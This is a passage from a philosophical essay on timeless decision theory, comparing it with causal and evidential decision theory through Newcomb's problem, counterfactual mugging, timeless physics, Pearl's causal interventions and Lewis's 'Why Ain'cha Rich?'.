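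A problem called counterfactual mugging shows why this doesn't fit TDT. In the version Wei Dai gave in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), an AI begins with $100 and a fair coin determines what happens next. If the coin lands heads, the AI may give up its $100 and gets nothing in return. If the coin lands tails, a predictor adds $10,000 to its balance, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Assume that the predictor is always right. Before the toss, the expected final balances are:

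Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

An agent at the start of time would commit to paying. An agent running Wei Dai's algorithm also pays, even after seeing heads, because the algorithm never sets the probability of tails to zero. An agent following TDT updates on what she has observed before she compares the possible outputs. Once she has seen heads, paying leaves her with nothing and refusing leaves her with $100, so she refuses. The explanation in terms of commitment wrongly implies that she would pay.

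Chris_Leong nearly sorted this out himself. He first wrote that under TDT the agent's model of the world stays the same when new information arrives, then corrected "TDT" to "UDT" and added that what stays the same is really a set of possible worlds. But his explanation of the name still covered both theories. He used "timeless decision theories" for a family that includes TDT, FDT and UDT, which is probably how a description of one theory got applied to another.

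Even for UDT, the "start" needn't be a moment in the history of the universe. In a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, someone suggested that an AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted at the time of writing its code. To find out, it would imagine a creator with enough time and computing power to write down the best output for every input the AI might receive. In a comment under the 2018 post, jessicata described an agent that commits to a policy early in "logical time", so that even a predictor with little computing power can tell what the agent will do. Logical time is the order in which reasoning settles questions, with the easy ones first. In both cases, "early" refers to the information the agent is allowed to use.

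### A future that nobody can change

The last section of the 2010 paper, on change and determination, comes closest to a claim about time itself. Yudkowsky asks the reader to think of spacetime, the whole of space and history, as a "timeless crystal", and warns against imagining it as a static painting. A painting stays the same from one minute to the next. Time is one of the directions within spacetime, and there is no clock outside it, so spacetime doesn't persist through time as a painting does.

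In the crystal, 8 a.m. is later than 7 a.m., and Andy's choice at 8 doesn't exist somewhere before he makes it. Someone who says that the future is "already there" seems to mean that 8 a.m. exists at 7 a.m., because "already" is a word about time. Talking this way makes it easy to slip back into thinking about the painting.

Yudkowsky argues that Andy still has reason to deliberate even though the crystal contains only one future. What happens at 8:01 follows from what happens at 8:00, including Andy's reasoning, and if he had reasoned differently, the outcome would have been different too. Yudkowsky thinks people who worry that deliberation is pointless are imagining a novel whose Author forces events back on course. If the Author has decided that a character will drown, the character can avoid the sea all his life and still drown in the bath. His decisions make no difference because the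 Author chose the ending separately and will arrange whatever is needed to reach it, and physics has no such Author.

TDT is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events, including people's decisions, settle later ones. The example of Andy is simplest if he is deterministic. But TDT is incompatible with fatalism, the view that later events will happen whatever people decide, because then all of the agent's possible outputs would lead to the same result and there would be nothing to choose between.

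Yudkowsky also thinks that talk of "changing the future" is misleading. Suppose a traffic light is red at 8:00 and green at 8:01. The light has changed, because it has different colours at different times. But it has only one colour at 8:01, and nobody can change what that colour is. When people say they have changed the future, they mean that they expected one thing and now expect another, which is a change in their map of the world. If Andy arrives expecting to take both boxes and leave with $1,000, then thinks it over and decides to take one, his prediction rises to $1,000,000, though the contents of the box stay the same throughout.

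This matters for Newcomb's problem because a common objection to taking one box is that it would require changing the past. On this account, Andy can't change the past or the future, but he still has decisions to make about the future. He can determine an outcome, in the sense that the outcome depends on what he decides. Yudkowsky thinks the contents of the box can depend on Andy's decision in this way.

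A defender of CDT can agree with nearly all of this. She can say that she never hoped to change the future, only to cause some of it, and that Andy's choice at 8 a.m. causes him to leave with certain boxes but doesn't cause the closed box to be full. The crystal still contains causes and effects in the same order. So the passage answers the complaint about changing the past, but it isn't an argument for taking one box. That argument still depends on the arrows from the computation node.

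### Physics with no time in it

The crystal has a time dimension. The physicist Julian Barbour has proposed a more radical picture without one, which he popularized in *The End of Time* (1999). In ordinary quantum mechanics, a wavefunction assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible arrangement of things, and these amplitudes change over time. Some attempts to combine quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity lead to an equation for the whole universe with no time variable. The wavefunction then assigns a single, unchanging amplitude to each possible arrangement of the universe.

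Barbour takes the equation literally and holds that only the arrangements exist. He calls them Nows. Some Nows contain what look like records, such as fossils, diaries and brains full of memories. These give the people in them the impression of a past, but on his view the records are just part of how each Now is arranged.

Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts in 2008 that presented Barbour's ideas sympathetically, which is probably one reason readers connected those ideas with TDT. He warned that experiments had not confirmed the physics. He also disagreed with Barbour on a point that bears on decision theory. Barbour thinks a single Now can contain an experience, while Yudkowsky thinks experience and thought need causal connections between arrangements. He therefore wanted an account of causation that doesn't mention time, and he looked for it in the same probability relations that underlie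 screening off.

Suppose two people toss fair coins, and a bell rings if the coins match. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the other. But someone who knows that the bell rang can infer either coin from the other. This pattern suggests causal arrows running from the coins to the bell. If the bell had instead been a common cause of how both coins landed, the coins would normally be correlated until one learned about the bell, and independent afterwards. So probabilities alone can sometimes indicate which variable is the effect, without any information about when the events happened.

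Philosophers disagree about how much of this is right. Baron, Evans and Miller, in *From Timeless Physical Theory to Timelessness*, distinguish two kinds of timelessness in Barbour's work. They argue that his claim that the world is timeless lacks a crucial account of the features a world would need in order to have time. Without that account, it is hard to tell whether the physics has eliminated time or only the variable t.

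The philosopher Jonathan Tallant argued in 2008 that one thing could still cause another in a world without time. He later conceded that an objection from Baron and Miller defeats his original argument, but he thinks a similar argument succeeds. Timeless physics gives TDT an extra problem because the theory's diagrams include ordinary causal arrows, such as the one from the copy's choice to the contents of the closed box. If time were unreal and causation were therefore impossible, the theory would lose those arrows, and nothing would connect Andy's decision to the money.

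If someone solved it, Andy would still need a way to talk about 7 a.m. and 8 a.m. Baron, Miller and Tallant, in *Temporal Fictionalism for a Timeless World*, argue that if the world is timeless, people can't keep treating their ordinary thoughts about time as literally true. But they also argue against giving up those thoughts, and defend treating them as a kind of fiction. The experimenters' schedule would then be a useful fiction, and Andy could plan by it as before.

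### An objection from the reality of time

In 2009, a reader commenting on *Towards a New Decision Theory* wrote that the denial of time was a basic error that was fashionable on the site. He argued that experience shows change is real, and that people overlook this because they are used to describing the world with mathematical structures that don't change. In his view, a static structure can be very useful for making predictions without reality being static too.

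The commenter added that one can accept even Barbour's wavefunction without giving up time. A wavefunction assigns each arrangement a phase, which is like the angle of a hand on a dial. The physicist David Bohm had a formula that uses the way the phase varies between arrangements to link them into a history. The commenter didn't favour Bohm's theory, but mentioned it to show that the mathematics doesn't settle whether time is real.

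One commenter said he hadn't tried to work out what timeless decision theory (TDT) was and wasn't trying to refute it, but he suspected that its basic features were logically independent of timeless physics. He suggested that someone restate the theory without presupposing timeless physics. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, TDT makes no claim about whether time is real, and holds only that an agent should reach the same decision whenever it thinks the problem over.

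The reply leaves out the computation, but it is right about physical time. The restatement the commenter asked for is that an agent should choose the output that would be best if every run of its computation, past, present or future, gave that output. Someone who believes that time passes can accept this unchanged. They may still reject it for other reasons, such as believing that an agent should consider only what its act causes.

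### Andy's game under three accounts of time

Philosophers who accept that time is real disagree about which parts of it exist. In a *block universe*, the past, present and future are all equally real, and "now" refers to the speaker's time just as "here" refers to the speaker's place. In a *growing block*, the past and present are real but the future is not, and reality grows as new events occur. Under *presentism*, only the present is real. If TDT depended on one of these accounts, Andy's reasoning should fail under the others.

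His reasoning at 8 a.m. has four steps:

1. He and his copy run the same computation, so they give the same output.
2. The copy's choice caused the experimenters to fill the closed box or to leave it empty.
3. If the output is "take one box", he gets $1,000,000, and if it is "take both", he gets $1,000.
4. He should therefore take one box.

The block universe is the easiest case for timeless decision theory, because the copy's choice and Andy's are both real and are related as step 1 describes. The only threat is fatalism, and distinguishing physics from a novel with an Author answers it.

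On the growing block view, Andy's choice at 8 doesn't exist yet at 7:30, when his copy chooses. Some people who hold this view also think that statements about what he will do at 8 are not yet true or false. The experimenters can still predict his choice and act on the prediction, because they only need to run the copy and see what it does. By the time Andy reasons about the box, the copy's choice is in the past and so is part of the block. Step 1 requires only that his own choice match it when he makes it.

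If a random event in Andy's head could make him choose differently from his copy, step 1 would hold only with some probability. Andy would then do the same calculation as for a predictor that makes mistakes. A believer in an open future might object that Andy's choice needn't match his copy's, because he could still go either way. But that objection is about chance, and it applies equally to a block universe that contains the same random events.

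Step 1 is harder to reconcile with presentism. At 8 a.m. the copy's run is over and, on this view, no longer exists, so it is unclear how Andy's choice can match it. But presentists already need an account of ordinary statements that relate something present to something past, such as that a daughter is taller than her late grandmother was, or that last night's frost killed the tomatoes. Whatever account they give should also cover "Andy chose as his copy did". Without one, they would also lose step 2 and most of what CDT relies on, because a cause is usually over by the time its effect is complete.

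TDT also doesn't require a presentist to believe in a computation that exists at no particular time, which she might find suspicious, because Yudkowsky uses the node to represent what someone doesn't know about the consequences of her beliefs. She can be uncertain about 678 × 987 without holding any view on where or when numbers exist.

Relativity is a problem for both presentism and the growing block, though the problem isn't specific to TDT. In Einstein's theory, observers who move differently can disagree about whether two distant events happen at the same time, and neither is wrong. This makes it hard to say which events are present, or where the growing block ends. *A Growing Block Conception of the Nature of Time*, a reply to a critic in the theology and science journal *Zygon*, defends absolute simultaneity by modifying Einstein's theory and treating points of spacetime as basic entities.

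Observers could disagree in this way about which calculator shows its answer first, the one in Mongolia or the one on Neptune. There is a fact about the order only if absolute simultaneity is real. The observer who was offered the four bets doesn't need to know, because her bets depend on whether the screens match. The node for the product has an arrow to each screen, whichever comes first.

Believing in a block universe doesn't make anyone a one-boxer either. Bob, the causal decision theorist who makes an exception of himself, could accept that his choice at 8 a.m. is as real as the predictor's visit at 7. He would still take both boxes, reasoning that the visit came first and that nothing he does at 8 causes what happened at 7.

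## How does a model of the decision differ from a model of the physical universe?

Suppose someone has a complete description of the physical universe at 6 a.m. on the day of Andy's game, including the computer Andy runs on. She also has the laws of physics and unlimited computing power. If the laws are deterministic, she can work out everything that happens next, and she might find that Andy takes only the closed box and leaves with $1,000,000. If the laws involve chance, she can work out a probability for each possible course of events. In both cases she gets a single forecast from her model, which includes Andy's choice.

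Andy needs a model that gives an outcome for each option, so that he can compare taking one box with taking both. A deterministic physical model gives an outcome only for the option he will actually take. A probabilistic model might show what tends to accompany each choice, but those are the correlations that EDT uses, and followers of CDT deny that Andy should decide by them.

If someone tries to fill in the missing entry by editing the physical model, the answer depends on when they make the edit. Suppose Andy in fact takes one box, and the experimenters copy him at 7 a.m. as before.

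| Edit to the physical model | Copy's choice | Closed box | Andy leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter Andy at 7:59 so that he takes both boxes | One box | Full | $1,001,000 |
| Alter Andy at 6:59 so that he takes both boxes | Both | Empty | $1,000 |

The laws of physics determine what follows from each altered state, but not which alteration Andy should consider when he asks what he would get by taking both boxes. The alteration at 7:59 gives CDT's answer, and the one at 6:59 gives the same payoff as TDT. So two people could agree on every physical fact about the game and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

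Under TDT, Andy makes neither edit. He leaves his state at 7 a.m. unchanged and supposes that the computation he is about to run has a different output. If physics is deterministic, no possible history matches that supposition, because his state at 7 a.m. and the laws of physics determine what the computer will do.

### Nobody left to intervene

The causal diagram of the wet pavement allows an intervention because the person with the bucket is outside it. Yudkowsky points out that a diagram of the whole universe would include everyone who might interfere. It would give a single prediction that covers all their actions, and nobody would be outside it to intervene.

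Judea Pearl, whose rule for interventions TDT borrows, had already accepted this in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a November 1996 public lecture reprinted at the end of his book *Causality*. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The equations of physics work equally well in either direction, so they don't seem to leave room for a one-way relation between cause and effect.

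Pearl's answer uses a machine with two parts. One doubles its input, so Y = 2X, and the other adds one to the result, so Z = Y + 1. If an engineer disconnects the doubler and holds Y at 0, the equation Y = 2X no longer applies and Z becomes 1. These equations can be rearranged as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which have the same solutions. But holding Y at 0 now means deleting Y = Z − 1, which makes X equal 0 and leaves Z free to take any value. The two versions predict different results from the same intervention, and only the diagram shows which equation describes the mechanism that the engineer replaces.

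Pearl imagined Russell asking how there could be two models when the equations of physics describe only one world. Pearl conceded that in a model of the entire universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Scientists avoid the problem by studying one piece of the universe and treating the rest as background, and their choice of piece can reverse the direction of causation. Pearl illustrated this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and rays of light. Someone who studies the part outside the body will say that the hand's motion changes the angle of the light, while someone who studies the brain will say that the light makes the hand move.

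Every decision theory that compares options has to model some that physics rules out. CDT's formula uses a "do" operator to represent an intervention on Andy's choice at 8 a.m., but a model of the whole universe leaves no more room for that intervention than for one on his computation. EDT has no "do" operator, but if the complete model gives taking both boxes a probability of zero, the probability of anything given that act is undefined. So it isn't enough to object that a timeless decision diagram contains options that physics rules out, because the models that CDT and EDT use contain them too.

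CDT has the advantage that its intervention at least resembles something that could happen in part of the universe, since an experimenter could grab Andy's hand at 8 a.m. and make him press a different button. TDT instead considers different outputs of a computation, which nobody could change any more than they could make 678 × 987 equal 669168. Yudkowsky therefore bases TDT's options on what the agent doesn't yet know. While Andy deliberates, he can imagine a world for each output his computation might have. All but one of these worlds are impossible, but he doesn't know which one is real.

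In the diagram, no arrow enters the computation node, so setting its value removes no arrows, and Andy gets the same figures as if he had learned the output.

### Inside or outside the world

Yudkowsky calls a model *Cartesian* if it puts a boundary between the agent and the world. The name refers to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from matter. In a *naturalistic* model, the agent is part of the world, and nothing marks the modeller's location.

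He thinks the Cartesian picture lies behind a familiar worry about free will. Imagine a diagram in which a decision has two causes, physics and the agent. If physics settles the decision completely, then

p(decision | physics) = p(decision | physics, agent)

and the agent seems to make no difference. Yudkowsky's answer is that the diagram is wrong to show the agent as a separate cause. An agent is made of atoms, so a complete description of the physics already includes her. Learning about her separately adds nothing, just as someone who has read a whole recipe learns nothing from hearing that it contains flour.

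Yudkowsky uses the term *future-in-isolation* for what would happen to part of the world if nothing outside disturbed it. An egg on a kitchen counter has a future-in-isolation in which it stays whole, and a cook who cracks it changes that future. People tend to think of their own actions in the same way, treating everything except themselves like the egg. Dividing the world in two like this usually works well, but it is less reliable when the rest of the world contains a copy of the agent's own reasoning, as in Andy's game.

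Yudkowsky prefers naturalistic models mainly because he thinks they are closer to the truth. No barrier between mind and world stops a falling anvil from crushing the brain that is doing the thinking. He also values naturalistic models for their simplicity and because they prevent the kind of exception that Bob makes for himself when he changes diagrams on his own turn.

Andy's diagram is naturalistic in most respects. It shows the causes of his decision and draws no boundary between agent and world, and an onlooker can use it too. But Andy's decision rule keeps part of that boundary, because it tells him to set only one node, which he has to identify as his own. An onlooker who uses the diagram to bet on Andy's choice doesn't set any node.

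*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a LessWrong post from 2018, drops the idea that an agent sets anything when it decides. It compares people to passengers who believe they are driving, and treats making a decision as discovering which of several possible worlds is the actual one. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then looks easy, because there are only two possible worlds, one in which the player takes one box and finds a million dollars, and one in which she takes both and doesn't.

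A commenter replied that cars have real steering wheels, which real drivers use to steer, and that the same reasoning would mean there are no cars, jumbo jets or anything else with parts. He seems right that words like "decide" and "steer" can describe large arrangements of atoms without implying anything magical. The list of worlds also doesn't settle whether a player should take both boxes. A defender of CDT can agree that no player will ever leave with $1,001,000, and still say that a player who found the million would have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both.

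### What does the computation node claim?

The diagram of the two calculators has an arrow from the product to each screen, although Yudkowsky denies that the product acts on the screens. He says instead that uncertainty about a computation behaves in a "causelike" way. Learning the product changes what an observer expects to see on both screens, just as learning about a common cause would, so he uses the same arrows for computations and physical causes.

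In "Timeless Decision Theory", Yudkowsky writes, "If you want objective reality, look at Feynman diagrams, not decision diagrams." Physicists use Feynman diagrams to organise calculations about how particles interact. His remark seems to conflict with the paper's abstract, which describes timeless diagrams as "more true in the sense of better representing physical reality".

Yudkowsky can include a node for the product that the calculators compute, which need not be a physical thing, if a diagram represents reality by giving the right predictions rather than by listing what exists. Adding the node corrects a prediction about what the calculators' physical screens will show. He treats the diagram's other variables in much the same way, since fundamental physics has no basic object called a calculator. He even regards probabilities as a useful approximation with no objective reality of their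 own.

A node in a causal diagram can have causes even if no arrows point to it. No arrows point to the season in the diagram of the pavement, though the tilt of the Earth's axis and its orbit round the Sun cause the seasons. Leaving these causes out of the diagram assumes only that they don't affect the pavement by a route it doesn't show. Likewise, Andy's decision is still part of nature even though no arrows point to his computation node.

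Yudkowsky compares psychology with aerodynamics to explain how a science can use terms that fundamental physics lacks. Engineers use quantities such as drag to predict how an aeroplane will fly because nobody can calculate the motion of every atom in it. Anyone who could would get the right answer without aerodynamics, since its laws have no effect on atoms beyond that of the laws of physics. He describes both aerodynamics and probabilities for computations as ways of coping with people's inability to work out everything that follows from their beliefs.

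The comparison with aerodynamics is a good defence of using the node for prediction, but a weaker defence of what TDT does with it. Engineers know from experience what happens when drag is higher, because they can change a wing's shape and have tried many shapes. Nobody has ever seen a correct calculation of 678 × 987 give anything but 669186. An agent that asks what would happen if its computation had a different output is also asking about a case that nobody can observe, which aerodynamics never has to predict.

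Yudkowsky's two statements are therefore consistent, though the one about physical reality is weaker than it sounds. Timeless diagrams represent the world better for someone who can't do the multiplication, but better forecasts aren't by themselves a reason to take one box.

### Trying the other action

Yudkowsky first says that an experiment couldn't settle the dispute, even if the diagrams are justified by their predictions. EDT, CDT and TDT each correctly predict the result of the action the agent actually takes, but they disagree about the actions it doesn't take. He then argues that TDT still has an advantage, because a follower of TDT can try the other action "just one time for curiosity" and get the result she predicted for it.

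Suppose Andy normally takes one box and predicts that he would get $1,000 by taking both. One day he takes both to see what happens. His copy was just as curious, so the closed box is empty and Andy gets $1,000. Now suppose a follower of CDT normally takes both boxes. He expects the closed box to be empty, so he predicts that he would get nothing by taking it alone. If he takes it alone to test his prediction, he gets $1,000,000.

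He can avoid the mistake only by changing his predictions for that round. Once he knows he will take one box, he expects $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from both. Yudkowsky objects that nobody lets physicists switch to a rival theory's predictions when they hear that an unusual experiment is coming.

EDT fails a similar test with chewing gum. Suppose abscesses are uncomfortable but not fatal, and each day brings a new risk of one. A woman without the gene follows EDT and avoids gum because she expects that if she chewed it, she would have the high rate of abscesses seen among chewers. If she chewed gum for a few months, she would find that her own rate stayed low.

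Yudkowsky also supplies a reply for the defender of CDT, who can say that this is the wrong experiment. The proper test is for some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the button. Both kinds of test fit in one table:

| Output of Andy's computation | What happens at 8 a.m. | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Andy takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Andy takes both | $1,000 |
| One box | An outside force makes him take both | $1,001,000 |
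| Both | An outside force makes him take one | $0 |

Followers of TDT and CDT who know how the game works should predict all four payoffs. Andy's own diagram represents the outside force as an intervention on his choice at 8 a.m., and no arrow runs from that choice to the closed box. The two sides disagree about which payoffs an agent should compare. Under TDT, an agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Under CDT, an agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 if the box is full, and $0 with $1,000 if it is empty. No experiment can settle which comparison is right, because both sides expect the same results.

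When Andy acts differently out of curiosity, the results match the alternatives he imagines, which could be useful to an agent that learns by trial and error. But he doesn't learn what he would have got on a single occasion with the contents of the box held fixed, which is what a follower of CDT wants to know.

The claim that only TDT can pass such tests also needs some qualification, because EDT and CDT each pass one. EDT correctly predicts $1,000 for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and CDT correctly predicts that giving up gum would raise the risk of abscesses. TDT is the only one of the three to get both problems right, and its success in Newcomb's problem depends on a predictor that can anticipate whims. If the predictor relied on Andy's past record, he would leave with $1,001,000 the first time he took both boxes out of curiosity. A diagram that linked the prediction to his decision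 that day would have led him to expect only $1,000.

### An observer who knows every consequence

Yudkowsky accepts that a logically omniscient agent, one that knew everything that followed from its beliefs, would have no use for the node. A short piece of algebra shows how the node's contribution shrinks as an observer learns more. Let p be the probability she gives to the product being 669186. Since the screens must match, the probability that both show 669186 is p. A diagram without the node gives p × p. The error is

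p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is 25 percentage points when p is 50%, about one point when p is 99%, and zero when p is 100%, so someone who has done the multiplication can leave out the node without loss.

This seems to be a problem for TDT. If the link between Andy and his copy disappears once somebody knows enough, perhaps it was only a gap in somebody's knowledge. A defender of CDT could add that such a gap has no effect on whether there is money in the boxes.

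Part of the link remains even for an omniscient observer. She would still know that both calculators multiply and that, because of how they work, both would have shown 669864 if people had typed in 678 × 988 instead. She would also know that if Andy had been more easily swayed by the dominance argument at 7 a.m., his copy would have been too. The agreement between the copies doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. But the copying at 7 a.m. is an ordinary cause of that agreement, and a follower of CDT can include it in his own diagram.

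The omniscient observer can't hold Andy's state at 7 a.m. fixed and still treat his output as an open question, because she knows what that state leads to. Only someone who hasn't finished the calculation can regard another output as possible. It seems fair to conclude that the match between Andy and his copy is a fact about the world, while the variable that takes different values for the same starting state reflects what the modeller hasn't yet worked out.

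I think a defender of TDT could say that this matters less than it might seem, because the modeller is Andy.

An agent that is still deliberating doesn't know the output of at least one computation, its own, so it can't take an omniscient observer's point of view. Acting without full knowledge is ordinary, as when someone bets on a die roll whose result is sealed in an envelope.

A bet on the envelope only has to be right about a number that is already there, whereas under TDT Andy must choose as if his output determined what is in the box. His ignorance explains how he can consider both outputs, but not why he should imagine different contents for each. TDT's reason is its rule against imagining that one computation gives two different answers, which followers of CDT reject.

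The diagram's dependence on what the modeller knows also creates a practical difficulty. In an online discussion of the 2010 paper, one reader objected that a network relating several computations may need redrawing when its user learns a new logical fact. Ordinary evidence seldom requires this. For example, a weather report changes the probability of rain but not the causal link between rain and wet pavement.

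Suppose someone's model has one node for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 and another for 50 × 101, with no connection between them. She then notices that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. She should now merge the two nodes because they must have the same value, even though nothing physical has changed except her brain.

The same thing could happen to Andy in the middle of a decision. Suppose he sees no connection between his reasoning and the predictor's program, and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that one exists. His expected gain from taking one box instead of both is then 0.0001 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = −$900, so he is inclined to take both. After another minute's thought, he proves that the program always gives the same answer as he does, and taking one box is now better by $999,000. The reader thought this made the procedure brittle, since resolving logical uncertainty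 is part of the procedure. Engineers revise their models too, so this needn't be fatal. But a complete theory would have to explain how an agent should revise its diagram while using it, and the 2010 paper offers no method for this.

### Can a mathematical fact explain a physical one?

Some philosophers would say that Yudkowsky conceded too much when he attributed the node to ignorance. They think that mathematical facts help to explain physical ones, and would do so even for an omniscient observer. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) proposes a way to analyse such explanations.

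The philosopher Alan Baker gives the example of North American cicadas, some of which have a life cycle of 13 years and others one of 17. Suppose that ecological constraints limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and that the cicadas' predators have regular cycles too. A 14-year cicada would overlap with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years. A predator with a 7-year cycle could be present every time the 14-year cicadas emerged, but it would coincide with 13-year cicadas only once in 91 years. Cycles of 13 and 17 years do well because those numbers are prime.

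Baron and colleagues analyse this by asking what would have been different if the mathematics had been different. They hold some facts fixed, change a mathematical fact, and trace the consequences through the rest using structural equations, the kind of mathematics that underlies Pearl's diagrams. The result resembles Yudkowsky's arrow from the product to each screen, but the arrow now represents an explanation rather than someone's uncertainty. Someone who could predict every cicada's behaviour from the motion of its atoms would still miss part of the explanation if she didn't know that 13 is prime.

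This requires Baron and colleagues to assume that genuine explanations of this kind exist, which they don't argue for. They also accept that the mathematical changes they consider are impossible, but they hold that people can entertain some impossible things.

According to a popular rival view, mathematics only represents physical facts, and those facts provide the whole explanation. On this view, a calculator shows 669186 because of its transistors, and the equation is a convenient way to describe what they do. Yudkowsky's remark about Feynman diagrams suggests he is closer to this view. Baker rejects it in *Mathematics And Explanatory Generality* (2017), using the cicadas and a new example involving bicycle gears to argue that the mathematics identifies structural facts that aren't tied to one physical system.

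Baker's argument has some appeal in the case of calculators. If one calculator used transistors and another used brass wheels, describing each mechanism separately would not seem to explain why they give the same answer. Someone who holds the rival view can reply that the two machines share a physical structure at some level of description, and that the equation only describes that structure. Much of the wider debate is about whether such cases show that numbers exist, but TDT can be used without settling that question.

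If Baker is right, the arrow from Andy's computation to his copy's choice could represent something in the world that would remain however much we knew. That still wouldn't show that Andy should take one box, because explaining something is different from controlling it. The fact that 13 is prime may explain when cicadas emerge, but cicadas can't control whether 13 is prime.

In Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, the player sees a large number and can't tell whether it is prime. She wins $1,000,000 if it is, and the predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take one box. Gardner remarked that she can't make the number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but in his terms she can't change her decision either, only determine it, and the predictor's choice of number depends on the computation that produces that decision. A causal decision theorist could accept this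 explanation of why the number is prime and still insist that the player should consider only what her act will cause.

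## Does the argument fail if causation is real and runs only forward?

Causal decision theorists argue that causes come before their effects, so nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can affect what the experimenters have already put in the closed box. He can only affect whether he leaves with the extra $1,000. They conclude that if being rational means trying to bring about good results, he should take both boxes.

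### Why only effects should count

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the principle behind this argument. Agents should choose acts that cause good outcomes, even when those acts are evidence of bad outcomes that they don't cause. His formula for the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", which the philosopher David Lewis defined as a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* quotes the passage in which he defines it.

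Andy needs only two of these hypotheses, that the closed box holds a million whatever he does and that it is empty whatever he does. The formula weights each by P(K), which is the same for every act. A third hypothesis, that his choice affects the contents, would favour taking one box, but it is false if causation is real and runs only forward, so it gets no weight.

*The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) points out that the case for taking both boxes doesn't require the prediction to come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't cause what ends up in the box. The experimenters could fill the box a minute after Andy chooses, in a sealed room that no news of his choice can reach, and the case would be just as good. If a time machine let his choice cause the earlier filling, CDT would recommend taking one box. Forward-only causation matters in the usual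 story because it guarantees that the choice has no effect on the contents.

Lewis's 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* traces the disagreement to two kinds of "if". One-boxers reason that if they take one box, they will be millionaires, while two-boxers reason that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. Both thoughts can be true of the same player, because the first is about what to expect on learning of her choice and the second is about what would be different if she chose differently and the past stayed the same. Lewis sets aside "backtracking" conditionals, in which a different choice now implies a different past. In TDT, a different choice by Andy leaves his state at 7 a.m. unchanged but implies a different choice by his copy at 7:30, which is enough for Lewis to object.

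In another essay Lewis objected that following the non-causal theory means adopting "an irrational policy of managing the news". Someone who leaves a doctor's letter unopened is also managing the news, since she controls what she finds out without changing her health.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

One-boxers taunt people who reason like this by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart, and Lewis took his title from that taunt. He gave the two-boxers' usual reply, that they never had a million in front of them, and added that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since "reward" could suggest that the irrational choice causes the payment. Yudkowsky, setting out the causal theorists' case, compares the predictor to a superintelligence that pays people for believing the sky is green. Someone might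 be glad to have that belief, but the payment wouldn't make it reasonable.

Joyce thinks the taunt "Why aren't you rich?" changes the subject. Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote his discussion of a conversation between Rachel, who took both boxes, and Irene, who took one. Rachel asks why Irene left the $1,000 behind, and Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich. Rachel already knows why she isn't rich, and Irene still hasn't answered her question about the $1,000.

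In *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica gives a better answer than Irene's. Erica agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but she still thinks she chose well, because one-boxing had a much higher expected value. So she agrees with causal decision theorists about the effects of her choice but disagrees with them about how to judge it.

Lewis didn't expect his reply to convert anyone. He asked whether one-boxers must at least concede that a good enough predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor that instead leaves a million only for players it predicts will make the choice that is irrational according to EDT, and the players know this.

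- Suppose taking one box is the irrational choice. Then people who take one box find a million, so taking one box is the better news and is rational after all.
- Suppose taking both is the irrational choice. Then people who take both find a million and also get the $1,000, so taking both is rational after all.
- Suppose the choices are tied, so that neither is irrational. Then the predictor never leaves a million, and taking both is better by $1,000, so they aren't tied.

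No predictor could make a follower of EDT expect to end up poor because she is rational by her own standard, since every such case contradicts itself. A follower of CDT does expect this in Newcomb's problem. Lewis called the result a standoff because two-boxers can consistently maintain that their poverty proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently deny it. The same contradiction would rule out such a predictor for a follower of TDT, provided that the prediction depended on her computation.

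Yudkowsky answers the charge of bribery by saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice, however the player arrives at it. It fills the box for anyone it expects to take only one box. The superintelligence in the sky example rewards a belief instead. Someone else might pay only people who decide by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody following a general theory of rational choice could collect that prize without abandoning the theory's method. Newcomb's predictor requires players to be irrational only if taking one box is itself irrational, which is the point in dispute.

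This weakens the comparison with bribery, but a causal decision theorist can still say that the predictor pays for a predicted choice and that the actual choice comes too late to affect the prediction. *Causal Decision Theory is false* puts more pressure on him by removing the predictor. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition, P, and she must take one of them:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
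| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to make Suzie take Bet 2. Suppose she is sure that the past determines everything she does. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But P is about the past, which she can't affect, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. CDT therefore recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose.

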